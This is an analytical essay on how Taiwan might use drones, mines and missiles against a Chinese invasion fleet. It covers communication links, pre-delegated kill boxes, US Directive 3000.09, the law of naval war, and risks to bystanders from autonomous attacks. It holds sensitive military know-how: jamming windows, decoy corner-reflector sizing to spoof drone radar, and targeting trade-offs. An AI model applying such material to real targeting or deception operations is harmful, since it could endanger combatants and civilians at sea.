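Underwater weapons have the weakest communication links. Seawater blocks ordinary radio, so a submerged vehicle has to surface or raise an antenna to receive an approval. Before launch, an officer can set how many ships an armed vehicle lets pass before attacking or, as Pettyjohn and Campbell also suggest, the sound or magnetic pattern it should match. Once a ship is in range, there is little time to ask for approval. Assuming the vehicle can hit ships within 1 km, a ship sailing at 15 knots would stay in range for about four minutes at most.

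Drone boats and long-range aerial drones can use radio throughout their journey if the link survives. In the outer layer, people could approve each attack through a mesh network or a satellite, but not reliably. Without that link, they could do so only for vessels that stay still. Pettyjohn and Campbell would have the boats follow pre-planned routes and attack what their sensors find inside a kill box.

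Links become easier to maintain between 40 and 5 km from the coast. A message would need at most four hops, and a single four-hop chain would work 81 percent of the time if each hop works 95 percent of the time, as assumed earlier. A drone flying 40 km at 185 km/h would arrive in 13 minutes, during which a landing craft would move 6 km. A person could approve individual attacks at this range during much of the battle, though large amphibious ships nearby might carry powerful jammers.

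In the last 5 km, the operator can pick a particular landing craft. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China's jamming aircraft to be out of range, but landing craft may carry smaller jammers. If a jammer cuts the link when a drone with pixel lock is 1 km from its target, the drone flies alone for 24 seconds at 150 km/h. In that time the craft moves about 185 metres, and the software has to keep following it. The operator can't change the decision during those 24 seconds, but had already chosen that particular craft. A fibre-optic drone has no radio signal to jam, so the operator can steer it away until impact as long as the cable holds.

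| Weapon | Contact after launch | What a person can approve | Last chance to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine or underwater vehicle | almost none | an area, and perhaps a ship count or signature | when laying or launching it |
| Long-range drone without a link | none | an area and a class of ship, or one vessel that stays still | at launch |
| Long-range drone with a mesh or satellite link | intermittent | a particular ship while the link holds | on the final approach |
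| Medium-range drone in the middle layer | intermittent, over shorter distances | a particular craft while the link holds | on the final approach |
| Radio-controlled drone with pixel lock | good until close to the target | a particular craft | seconds before the hit |
| Fibre-optic drone | continuous while the cable holds | a particular craft | just before the hit |

The attacks grow denser towards the shore, so drones would be used most heavily where individual approval is easiest. A person would be least able to approve attacks ship by ship in the outer layer, where early hits would prevent the most later trips.

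## What pre-delegation means and what the rules allow

A drone that loses its link before it finds a ship can only follow instructions it already has. Those instructions are a form of pre-delegation, because a commander has authorised the attack in advance.

An officer pre-delegates an attack decision by setting a rule that a subordinate or a weapon will later apply to targets the officer has never seen. An order to attack any barge that appears off a certain beach before noon is such a rule. Sending a drone at a particular landing barge standing on the seabed is not pre-delegation, even if the drone takes 26 minutes to arrive, because the officer has already decided to attack that barge.

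### Authority for people and authority for weapons

A general can authorise every coastal company commander to attack landing craft without asking first. A person still considers each craft or salvo and can refuse to approve the attack. In the formula for the decision rate, D stays the same, but more people share the approvals.

A general can also delegate the authority to attack to the weapons themselves, by launching drones that attack any ship their radars find. Nobody then considers each ship before it is attacked. One approval covers more weapons, so D falls.

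The two kinds also deal with different breaks in communication. If China cuts off headquarters from the launch teams, giving junior officers authority lets the teams keep fighting. It doesn't help if China cuts off a launch team from its drones, because the officers can't see what the drones have found.

A commander can delegate to both junior officers and weapons by letting lieutenants open kill boxes, areas where weapons may attack without further approval. A useful question about any plan is therefore whether someone with authority could still refuse the attack when a weapon selects a particular ship.

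### Four forms, from narrow to wide

| Form | What a person decides | What the weapon settles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named ship | which ship to attack, and roughly when | route and aim point | a soldier marks a landing craft in a drone's video |
| A class of ship in a kill box | class, area and period | which ships fit the class, and which to hit | an underwater vehicle attacks ships with a certain magnetic or acoustic pattern |
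| Any ship in a kill box | area and period | which ship to hit | a long-range drone locks on to the first ship its radar detects |
| An automatic response | trigger and response | whether the trigger has occurred, when to fire and at what | a ship's gun fires at anything small, fast and incoming |

The automatic response leaves the least to a person, because even the decision to start shooting depends on a preset condition. Taiwan could, for instance, order its units to launch if they had heard nothing from headquarters for an hour and a fleet was within 80 km. The response would be automatic if software checked those conditions and launched the drones without anyone deciding that the battle should begin. If an officer checked them, the order would instead be a case of giving authority to junior people.

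The size of the kill box can matter as much as the form. If there were one bystander for every 100 square kilometres of sea, the outer layer, 40 km deep along 360 km of coast, would contain about 144, and a box 10 km square would contain one. Time matters too, since a trawler at 8 knots can travel 7 km into a box open for half an hour and 44 km into one open for three hours. If the weapons sometimes mistook bystanders for troop carriers, a short order to attack any ship in a small box around the fleet could therefore endanger fewer bystanders than a day-long order to attack only troop carriers everywhere.

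### Mines, missiles and ship defences

Navies have used weapons that attack under preset conditions for more than a century. A contact mine explodes when any hull touches it, so a minefield is the oldest working example of authority to attack any ship in an area. Later mines respond to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure, which lets the navy that lays them limit the kinds of ship they attack. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War sat in deep water and released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine.

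Mines are good evidence that states accept weapons that kill crews without anyone deciding to attack the particular ship. In 1907, diplomats at The Hague regulated contact mines but did not ban them. Pettyjohn and Campbell draw on this precedent when they compare an armed underwater vehicle to a mine with a ship counter. The comparison works for a vehicle that waits in one place, but less well for a drone that searches for ships. A moored mine endangers only vessels that come to it, and neutral crews can avoid the area if a warning is published.

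A crew can fire a Harpoon antiship missile along a bearing without knowing the target's distance, and the missile then searches for a ship. This is a closer precedent for the outer layer, because the crew accepts that the missile will make the final selection. In the Falklands War, two Argentine Exocets hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship carrying helicopters, after British chaff had probably drawn the missiles away from a warship.

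The missile searches a narrow strip for a few minutes, though, and its crew usually has recent evidence that a warship is there. A drone with a range of 300 km that flies 80 km to the edge of the outer layer has 220 km left, enough to search for 71 minutes at 185 km/h. By then the fleet and any bystanders could have moved.

Ship air defences come closest to a fully automatic response. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on many American and allied warships, has a mode in which it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires without a further order. It has this mode because the crew may have very little time to respond. A missile that appears 25 km away and flies at 2,500 km/h (both figures assumed) arrives in 36 seconds.

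These systems are a weak precedent for attacking a fleet, though supporters of autonomous weapons often cite them. The missiles they shoot down have no crew, are already attacking, and leave the ship's crew no time to ask for approval. Chinese troop carriers would have thousands of people on board and would be within reach for about three hours. The loitering surface-to-air missiles in Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan are an intermediate case, because they defend the launch teams but do so by patrolling an area in search of aircraft, including transports full of soldiers.

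| Weapon | Attacks crewed targets | Where it searches | Time from a person's last decision to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moored mine | yes | nowhere, it waits | days or months |
| Missile fired along a bearing | yes | a narrow strip | minutes |
| Automatic ship defence | rarely | around its own ship | seconds after the threat appears, though the crew may have switched it on hours before |
| Long-range drone in a kill box | yes | a wide area | up to about an hour and a half |

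Each feature of the long-range drone that worries people has a precedent in one of the older weapons, but none of those weapons combines a crewed target, a wide search and a long delay.

### The plan to attack any ship

Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan is the fullest public design for a drone defence of Taiwan. In the outer layer, they give up choosing the most valuable targets in favour of "unrestricted strikes on any ship approaching Taiwan," and people don't approve the ships one by one. On the scale above, that is authority to attack any ship in a kill box.

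The limits of that authority are unclear because Pettyjohn and Campbell describe them in three ways: any ship approaching Taiwan, any ship the weapons encounter, and all Chinese vessels. Authority to attack any ship encountered would include a Panamanian freighter passing through the strait, but authority limited to Chinese vessels would not. A Chinese ferry returning empty is a Chinese vessel but is not approaching Taiwan. A drone whose radar locks on to any ship can follow only the version that covers every ship it encounters, unless a commander keeps other ships out of the kill box.

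Other parts of the plan give drones less choice of target. Underwater vehicles would attack only a given class of ship, identified by its magnetic or acoustic pattern, and near the shore a soldier would pick each landing craft to attack. The plan therefore relies on pre-delegation most heavily far from shore, where Pettyjohn and Campbell expect communication links to fail.

### Whether full autonomy is necessary

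The Belfer Center makes the stronger claim that fully autonomous weapons are necessary for an American defence of Taiwan. It defines them as systems that can carry out missions without human intervention once someone has activated them. It argues that weapons that depend on an operator fail where jamming makes communication impossible, and that better Chinese jamming would make this true of more of the strait. The Center adds that autonomous weapons need fewer people and can process information faster than humans.

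This is a good argument for weapons that can finish an attack alone, but a weaker one for giving them much freedom to decide what to attack. An old radar-guided missile can finish its attack alone without that freedom, and so can a drone sent to a fixed position.

According to the paper, the advanced weapons it describes were at least five years away in late 2024. If so, Taiwan would have to fight a war in 2027 with cruder ones. A drone that can't tell a troop carrier from a tanker would need permission to attack any ship, whereas a better one could be limited to troop carriers. Better software could therefore reduce how much a commander has to pre-delegate, even though it makes the weapon more autonomous.

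The Belfer Center also thinks American leaders would be unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a blockade, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can fully explain how the software reaches decisions. They might limit such systems to gathering intelligence or laying smart mines. Taiwan would face a similar problem if coast guard and militia ships surrounded the island without landing anyone, because a rule written for an invasion would be dangerous if it took effect then. Before any kill box opened, a person would have to decide that the invasion had started.

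The case for individual approval is strongest when the targets are ships rather than drones. It would take a dozen approvers, whom an army could easily spare, and they would also save weapons. If there are two decoys or bystanders for every target, as assumed earlier, disabling 100 troop carriers would take 12,000 drones if they attack any ship, or 4,000 if people direct them at the right ones.

People can also respond to events nobody foresaw when the order was written. A crew may surrender, a ship may stop to rescue survivors, or the two governments may agree on a ceasefire while a hundred drones are still searching. Individual approval also usually makes it possible to find out afterwards who decided to attack a particular ship and what that person knew.

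All of this depends on a communications link to the drones. Without one, a commander who insists on individual approval cannot attack moving ships in the outer layer, where hits count the most. If the fleet is certainly hostile and few bystanders remain, a small kill box is easier to justify than letting the fleet pass. This argument supports using a kill box only when the link fails.

### The American directive

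The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It would apply to an American hellscape but doesn't bind Taiwan. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. American diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible word and that judgment need not mean manual control. People can exercise judgment when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon, and a commander who opens a kill box makes those decisions. A Pentagon official said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense.

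The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The four forms fit these definitions as follows:

- A drone with pixel lock is semi-autonomous, because the soldier has chosen the craft. A salvo sent at an identified group of landing craft probably is too.
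- A drone that searches a kill box is autonomous, whether it attacks one class of ship or any ship. The military may use it, but senior officials normally have to approve the weapon before development and again before it enters service.
- An automatic gun that defends a crewed ship against a sudden or very large attack doesn't need that extra review, as long as an operator supervises it.

So the directive treats defence against missiles more leniently than a search for ships to attack. It also requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask for instructions. A kill box with firm limits is compatible with that requirement, but an order to attack any ship anywhere until further notice would be hard to justify.

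People who authorise, direct or operate a permitted weapon must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). A commander therefore can't defend a bad order by pointing out that the weapon passed its review.

The 2023 text of the directive did not change in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June 2026, The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed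 by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet.

The argument about the revision is partly about definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, and recommends tightening the definitions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The difference would matter off Taiwan. If software picks the ship, assigns the drones and shows an officer one recommendation, the drones count as semi-autonomous because the officer formally made the selection, even though the software may have done most of the selecting beforehand.

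American targeting doctrine is moving towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. In a new chapter on the future, the military foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions." That could still be true of a kill box if opening the box counts as the critical decision.

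Some senators want firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law. In a letter about the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating these weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. China could attempt this by sending decoys in among fishing boats.

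### Taiwan's orders to act without waiting

Taiwan has already decided to delegate authority to people lower in the chain of command. Its defence ministry wrote in a report to legislators in late 2025 that if China attacked suddenly, all units would carry out their combat missions under decentralised command, without waiting for orders.

The reason is that China would strike headquarters and networks first. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect centralised command to hurt the Chinese landing force, because units that lose their leaders on the way to the beach may struggle to adapt. Taiwan's units would have the same weakness if they could fire only on orders from Taipei.

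An order to fight without waiting doesn't establish what each unit may attack. Under the same order, a coastal company could fire at landing craft its soldiers can see, and a drone unit could open a kill box 60 km offshore. Taiwan would be delegating far more authority in the second case. A clear order would also state the area, the class of target, the event that starts the authority and the time it ends.

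It should probably limit the number of weapons as well. If ten launch units shared Taiwan's 696 missiles and each independently decided to attack the first ships it detected, they could use up most of the stock on the fleet's escorts or decoys. A commander could let each unit release 20 missiles on its own authority and keep the other 496 for later raids, but units that lost contact might never receive permission to fire the rest of theirs.

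Decentralised command also requires training that Taiwan may not have. Pettyjohn and Campbell find that training standards vary between professional soldiers, reservists and conscripts, and that units lack a shared understanding of how they would fight. That is a serious problem for this kind of pre-delegation, because lieutenants who have never practised together may read the same order differently, and the commander who could correct them may be out of reach.

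The ministry seems to recognise that buying drones isn't enough. *De l’Ukraine au détroit de Taïwan* (2026), an article in Le Grand Continent, describes the defence minister, Wellington Koo, citing Ukraine as a model at an army drone training centre in November 2025. The article argues that Taiwan has to adapt its doctrine, training and command as well as its equipment. Decentralised orders are a step towards this, but they don't permit weapons to choose their own targets.

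### The law of war at sea

No treaty requires separate human approval for every weapon or ship. An attack's legality depends on whether the target is a military objective and whether its planners took enough care. The most widely used guide is the San Remo Manual of 1994, in which a group of lawyers and naval experts restated the customary rules. The manual isn't a treaty, and Taiwan can't join most treaties because few governments recognise it as a state. But customary rules on sparing civilians would still apply to both sides, even if Beijing called the war an internal matter.

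Applied to the vessels in an invasion, the rules work roughly like this:

| Vessel | May Taiwan attack it? |
|---|---|
| Warship or landing craft | yes, unless it has surrendered |
| Ferry or merchant ship carrying troops or military cargo | yes |
| Chinese merchant ship sailing in a convoy with warships | yes |
| Militia boat acting as a decoy or reporting positions | yes |
| Coastal fishing boat that is only fishing | no |
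| Neutral merchant ship passing through | no, unless it helps the fleet |
| Hospital ship | no, unless it abuses its protection |

Civilian ownership therefore doesn't protect a ferry full of soldiers, although the same ferry would normally be protected if it carried only civilian passengers. Radar can't show how China is using the ship. A convoy makes the judgement easier, because a Chinese merchant ship that sails with warships loses its protection whatever is on board.

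Anyone who plans or carries out an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. "Feasible" means what is practical at the time. If jamming has cut every link, the officer doesn't have to check the target by camera. But it still matters what precautions the officer could have taken before launch, such as checking recent radar pictures, making the kill box smaller or picking a more selective weapon.

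Of the four forms, authority to attack any ship is therefore the hardest to justify in law. It may be lawful in a small area where a commander has good reason to think that every vessel belongs to the fleet. Hospital ships are the most obvious difficulty, because China's navy has several and would probably send some to collect the wounded. A drone that attacks any ship can't make an exception for them, so the commander would have to place the area away from them.

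Taiwan could declare a danger zone, as Britain did for 200 nautical miles around the Falklands in 1982, and warn other ships to leave. The warning would help mainly as evidence, because a ship that stays after the others have left is more likely to belong to the invasion. The San Remo Manual applies the same rules inside such a zone as outside, so a ship doesn't become a lawful target just by being there. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal held that the German admiral Karl Dönitz broke the law by ordering the sinking of neutral ships without warning in declared zones.

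Taiwan would need to declare the zone early. A merchant ship halfway along 360 km of coast would have to sail 180 km to reach either end, which takes six and a half hours at 15 knots. A fleet leaving China at the same speed would reach the outer layer in a little over three hours. If Taiwan declared the zone only when the fleet sailed, many ships would still be inside when the first drones arrived. Most could get away if Taiwan declared it when the bombardment began, days earlier.

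The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines requires an anchored contact mine to become harmless if it breaks loose, and the side that lays it must warn shipping as soon as military circumstances allow. Similar limits would make sense for an underwater vehicle that waits for ships, because one that stayed armed after the war could sink a fishing boat years later.

The argument from numbers depends on what counts as an "attack", which the law doesn't settle either. A lawyer who treats every strike as an attack will want a fresh judgement for each ship, while one who treats the whole raid as the attack can accept a single judgement, provided the person making it considered everything the raid might hit. The broader reading is more workable off Taiwan, but the wider the raid, the harder it is to believe that anyone considered all of it.

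### The UN talks

A new agreement could eventually require people to check individual targets, and diplomats came close to proposing this in 2026. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Until the last day of a session that ended on 4 September, the draft text would have required a human to verify any AI-selected target before a strike.

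American and Russian diplomats had it removed from the draft, along with requirements that the weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which summarises the Washington Post's report. In RTVI's version, the changes came within about 15 hours, too fast for small delegations to follow. The draft was only advisory, but the deletion shows that the two governments are far from accepting a rule that would forbid kill boxes for autonomous weapons.

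When the treaty's members met again in November, they gave a group of experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

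The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The treaty would probably ban drones that choose on their own which soldiers on a beach to attack. Drones that search for ships would only be restricted, unless governments decided that a weapon that might hit any of a dozen vessels was too unpredictable to allow.

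Taiwan isn't a member of the convention and can't vote in the talks, but China can. The experts have until 2028 to finish, and Xi expects his forces to be ready by 2027.

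## What attacks without individual approval would get wrong

An order to attack any ship in a kill box can be lawful and still go badly. The drones may hit ships that have nothing to do with the invasion, or be used up on decoys. They may also attack a fleet that was only holding an exercise, or keep attacking after a ceasefire.

People make some of these mistakes too, even when they have a working radar picture and time to talk to each other. Unsupervised drones should therefore be compared with human approvers as they perform in combat, mistakes included.

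### What a small radar can tell apart

The radar that Pettyjohn and Campbell want in Taiwan's long-range drones would guide them towards any strong echo from the sea. Such a radar can measure a ship's distance, approach speed and echo strength, and can ignore echoes outside a set area if the drone can determine its own position. It can't detect a flag or distinguish a deck full of soldiers from one full of containers.

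Echo strength is also easy to fake. The corner reflectors that militia boats would probably carry are metal plates joined at right angles, which send a radar pulse straight back where it came from. For a three-sided reflector, the apparent size of the echo is

**σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ²**

where a is the length of an edge and λ is the radar's wavelength. At an assumed wavelength of 3 cm, edges of one metre give about 4,700 square metres. By a common rule of thumb in radar engineering, that is the echo of a ship of a little under 1,000 tons. Doubling the edges makes the echo 16 times as strong, like a ship of about 6,000 tons. Edges of 3.5 metres would match an amphibious ship of 25,000 tons, and a trawler could carry a reflector that size.

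Each of the militia's tricks works against a different sensor: reflectors against radar, false heat sources against infrared cameras, and false radio signals against receivers that home in on a ship's transmissions. A drone that carried two of these sensors and attacked only when both agreed would force China to fake both signals on the same boat.

Some expensive missiles already do more than follow a radar echo. Norway's Naval Strike Missile has an infrared camera and software meant to recognise the ship it was sent to attack. But most published research on automatic ship recognition uses satellite or aerial images in which people have labelled the ships. In these tests, software is usually good at finding ships on open water but worse at telling similar types apart. The ships in the images also aren't trying to fool it. A good camera could probably tell a large amphibious ship from a trawler,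 but it would have much more trouble telling a ferry full of soldiers from an identical ferry full of passengers.

Even in peacetime, Taiwan has found it hard to identify a single militia boat. On 16 August 2026, a fishing boat, the Minfudingyu 07902, approached Taiwan's restricted waters off the east coast alongside a Chinese coast guard ship and a research vessel. According to Khaleej Times' *Taiwan says China using militia boats to expand 'battlefield preparation'* (2026), a Taiwanese aviation company documented the group with radar, infrared images and the identity signals that ships broadcast. Taiwan's coast guard said only that the boat showed "characteristics" of the militia, and put it on a watchlist. Three kinds of sensor could establish which boat it was but not for certain what it was doing there, and a long-range drone would have only one sensor and a few minutes.

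### Hits on bystanders

Suppose 30 bystander vessels share an area with 300 invasion vessels, and hits fall evenly across all 330. Then about 9% of the hits (30/330) land on bystanders.

Taiwan could reduce wrong attacks by declaring an exclusion zone, by having people approve attacks, or both. The table assumes that merchant ships are spread evenly along 360 km of coast and that, when they hear the warning, nine in ten head for the nearer end at 15 knots and the rest stay. Of the two approvers described earlier, the careful one refuses 80 percent of wrong attacks and the hurried one refuses 30 percent. Both also refuse 5 percent of right attacks.

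| Warning before the drones arrive | Bystanders left | Attack any ship | Hurried approver | Careful approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 hours | about 17 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6.5 hours or more | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

*Hits on bystanders per 100 hits*

On these assumptions, an early warning protects bystanders better than a careful approver does, and using both protects them best. A warning also works where jamming blocks approvals, because it goes to merchant ships before the battle instead of to drones during it.

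The assumption that hits fall evenly probably understates the bystanders' share, because merchant ships can't shoot back or fire chaff. In Schulte's data, 91 percent of missiles fired at ships without defences hit, compared with 45 percent of those fired at ships that defended themselves after 1982. If weapons locked on to all 330 vessels equally but hit at those rates, bystanders would take 17 of every 100 hits. Size matters too. If the bystanders were large freighters, each three times as likely to attract a drone as an average invasion vessel, they would take 23 of every 100 hits. If they were fishing boats, each a third as likely to attract one, they would take three.

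A small percentage can also amount to many hits. In the middle case Taiwan launches 12,000 drones, and by Pettyjohn and Campbell's factors about 3,000 of them hit something. Nine percent of those is roughly 270 hits on 30 bystanders, an average of nine each. At that rate, an order to attack any ship means hitting practically every bystander that stays in the area, and even a warhead too small to sink a destroyer could easily sink a fishing boat.

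### Ships that have a reason to stay

A warning to leave doesn't help with vessels that need to be in the battle area. Hospital ships go where the wounded are, and their white paint and red crosses don't show up on radar. Taiwan could exclude the area around them from its kill boxes, but they move. A hospital ship at 15 knots sails 12 km in the time a drone flies 80 km, so keeping drones 5 km away from it on arrival requires an exclusion circle 17 km in radius. Each circle covers about 900 square kilometres, or 6 percent of the outer layer. If the drones may search until they run out of fuel, the radius grows to about 50 km, more than the depth of the layer. Either the drones' search time has to be short or the hospital ship has to stay in an announced place, where Chinese troop carriers could shelter beside it.

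The battle would also create more ships that drones should avoid hitting. If the defence disabled 100 ships and one in five had another vessel alongside taking people off (an assumption), 20 rescue vessels would be stationary and easy to hit. A drone could also strike a ship whose crew was already in the lifeboats. This wouldn't be rare, since Pettyjohn and Campbell count half of all hits in their calculation as landing on ships that no longer needed hitting.

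Taiwan's own vessels are at risk as well. The concept sends drones, missiles and drone boats into the same waters at nearly the same time, and a radar that locks on to any ship may lock on to a Taiwanese drone boat. Taiwan's aircraft face a similar risk. Pettyjohn and Campbell judge that an Iranian-style 358, a loitering missile with an optical sensor, would work best against slow, propeller-driven drones, so it might also hit Taiwan's minelaying multirotors and many of its attack drones. Commanders could keep the weapons apart by giving each type its own area and hours, which takes planning beforehand but no approvals in flight.

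### Drones spent on decoys

If a share d of the contacts are decoys, and decoys attract drones as strongly as ships do, the number of drones needed per ship is

**40 / (1 − d)**

If half the contacts were decoys, the defenders would use 80 drones per real ship instead of 40, or 24,000 instead of 12,000 for a fleet of 300. At the $100,000 per drone assumed earlier, the extra 12,000 would cost $1.2 billion. Even at an assumed $1 million to equip and crew each decoy boat, China would pay only $300 million for 300 of them.

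The next table compares ways of avoiding that waste. It assumes that 60 percent of drones have a working link throughout their search, and that a drone keeps searching after a refusal. The better seeker accepts 90 percent of real ships but also 30 percent of decoys. The approver with normal errors is the careful one from the previous table.

| How the drones choose | Drones per ship, no mistakes by approvers | Drones per ship, normal errors |
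|---|---|---|
| Attack any contact | 80 | 80 |
| Better seeker, no approver | 53 | 53 |
| A person must approve, and drones without a link don't attack | 67 | 81 |
| A person can veto, and drones without a link attack anyway | 50 | about 58 |

The better seeker is worth buying if it raises the drone's price by less than half, which is less than $50,000 on a $100,000 drone. Requiring approval saves weapons only if the links or the approvers are better than assumed here. With 80 percent of links working, the figure with normal errors falls from 81 to about 60.

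A veto wastes fewer drones than required approval, because a person can still call off an attack when there is a link, and drones without a link can attack anyway. But it also means that 40 percent of the drones attack without anyone checking the target. A veto therefore suits a commander who cares more about saving drones than about sparing trawlers.

Pettyjohn and Campbell reply that with enough cheap weapons, Taiwan wouldn't need to select targets carefully, so it could do without the live tracks and long-range links that selection requires. Drones that go after the wrong target can also still help. A Chinese warship may use an interceptor on a drone heading for a decoy, and attacks deep in the fleet scatter its formation whatever they hit.

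The reply is convincing for cheap, plentiful weapons but much weaker for Taiwan's 696 Harpoons and Hsiung Fengs, which Taiwan couldn't replace during the war. If half of them went to decoys, they would disable about 55 ships instead of 110. Because the ground-launched Hellfire costs $50,000 to $100,000, Pettyjohn and Campbell themselves would reserve it for priority targets such as landing craft. The same logic would apply to a long-range drone if it also costs about $100,000. Whether Taiwan could use large numbers of drones instead of selecting targets depends on the drone's price, and nobody outside the programme knows what Taiwan would pay.

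The proposed ship counter for underwater vehicles is a simple way to select targets without a communications link. China could defeat it by sending trawlers ahead of its fleet, since ten trawlers would use up a count of ten.

### Opening a kill box on a false alarm

In early November 2026 China gathered more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels across the western Pacific and around Taiwan without announcing an exercise. A senior Taiwanese official said the drills included simulated attacks on cities, some of them in Taiwan (The Straits Times, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026). A Chinese submarine also fired an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland.

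Antena 3's *Amenințarea în jurul Taiwanului crește* (2026) reports that on 28 October Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map showing more than 30 navy ships and almost 20 from the coast guard and other agencies. The total roughly doubled by the peak, then fell to about 70 on 13 November. The smallest fleet used in these calculations is 100 vessels, so an automatic rule that opened kill boxes at that number would have started a war.

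A system that attacked without individual approval would also have attacked by mistake in December 2025. More than 100 Chinese ships were at sea across East Asia at one point that month, according to Telegraph India's *Over 100 Chinese ships deployed in East Asia*, although the number near Taiwan barely rose. On 29 December, China began an exercise named Justice Mission 2025, with live fire in zones around the island. Chinese forces rehearsed blockading ports and approaching Taiwan from several directions. The Irish Times' *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports* (2025) counts it as the sixth such exercise since 2022 and reports that Taiwanese analysts find the drills increasingly hard to distinguish from invasion preparations.

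Counting only ships close to Taiwan would cause fewer false alarms. When China surrounded the island in April 2025, Taiwan's defence ministry reported 21 warships and four coast guard vessels, according to TRT World's *Taiwan mobilises aircraft and ships as China conducts large-scale war drills*. An invasion fleet would be far larger.

A rule based on distance alone would not work, because Chinese warships are inside the outer layer on ordinary days. Mint's *How China's navy is tightening the noose on Taiwan* (2026) reports that five or six of them are around Taiwan at almost all times, and that they tend to stay just beyond 24 nautical miles (about 44 km) from the coast.

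Rare events make even a good alarm unreliable. Suppose the chance of an invasion in a given year is 2 percent (an assumption), and a rule detects every invasion but also goes off for two exercises a year. Only one alarm in 101 would be real. If better evidence cut the false alarms to one in 50 years, half of all alarms would still be false. The evidence for opening a kill box therefore has to be something that exercises almost never produce:

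| Evidence | Could it appear without an invasion? |
|---|---|
| Over 100 Chinese vessels at sea | yes, in December 2025 and November 2026 |
| Warships within 80 km | yes, on most days |
| Jamming or a cyberattack | yes |
| A unit loses contact with headquarters | yes, through a fault or a cut cable |
| Loaded ferries and landing craft heading for Taiwan | possibly, if an exercise included a feint |
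| Missile strikes across Taiwan | only in a war, though perhaps not an invasion |

The automatic rule imagined earlier, which launches after an hour of silence if a fleet is within 80 km, relies on two of the weakest rows. A cut cable during the November exercise might have set it off.

The defence would lose little by waiting for missile strikes if, as expected, the bombardment comes before the crossing, because a fleet that sails when the first missiles land needs more than three hours to reach the outer layer. An exercise that turns into an attack would be harder to handle. *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports warnings from Western analysts that forces already in place could switch to war within minutes, and that frequent drills may make the defenders complacent. But most of the ships already close to Taiwan would be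 warships. The troop carriers would still have to cross, which would give somebody time to decide.

That person should probably be the president or the defence minister for as long as either can be reached. If neither can be, Taiwan's standing order to fight on without instructions applies. A local commander would know from a missile strike on the base that war had started, but not from a dead telephone alone. Even after a strike, the commander would want some sign that an invasion force was crossing the strait before releasing drones against any ship, because China could bombard the island to enforce a blockade.

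Starting the attacks by mistake, when no invasion was under way, would do the most harm to bystanders, because nobody would have warned merchant ships to leave. One mixed raid on an exercise would disable about ten Chinese ships and give China a reason to invade.

### Calling weapons back

A ceasefire raises the opposite problem. In the middle case, Taiwan launches 4,000 drones an hour. Each takes at least 26 minutes to reach the edge of the outer layer and, with a range of 300 km, can stay in the air for 97 minutes. Between 1,700 and 6,500 drones would be in the air when the two governments agreed to stop, depending on how long the drones search and not counting those that had crashed or been shot down.

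For aerial drones, this problem ends in less than two hours, when they run out of fuel. A ceasefire could take effect two hours after the last launch, if both sides knew to include that delay. A drone boat with a range of 750 km could keep going for more than 13 hours at 30 knots. Mines and waiting underwater vehicles stay dangerous until a timer disarms them or somebody sweeps them, so the commander has to set the time limit before laying them.

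A recall signal is also easier to deliver than an approval. The approver needs a picture of about 50 kilobytes and must send an answer back. A coded order to stop might take only 50 bytes and travels one way. Taiwan could send it slowly and repeatedly from many transmitters, which would make it harder to jam.

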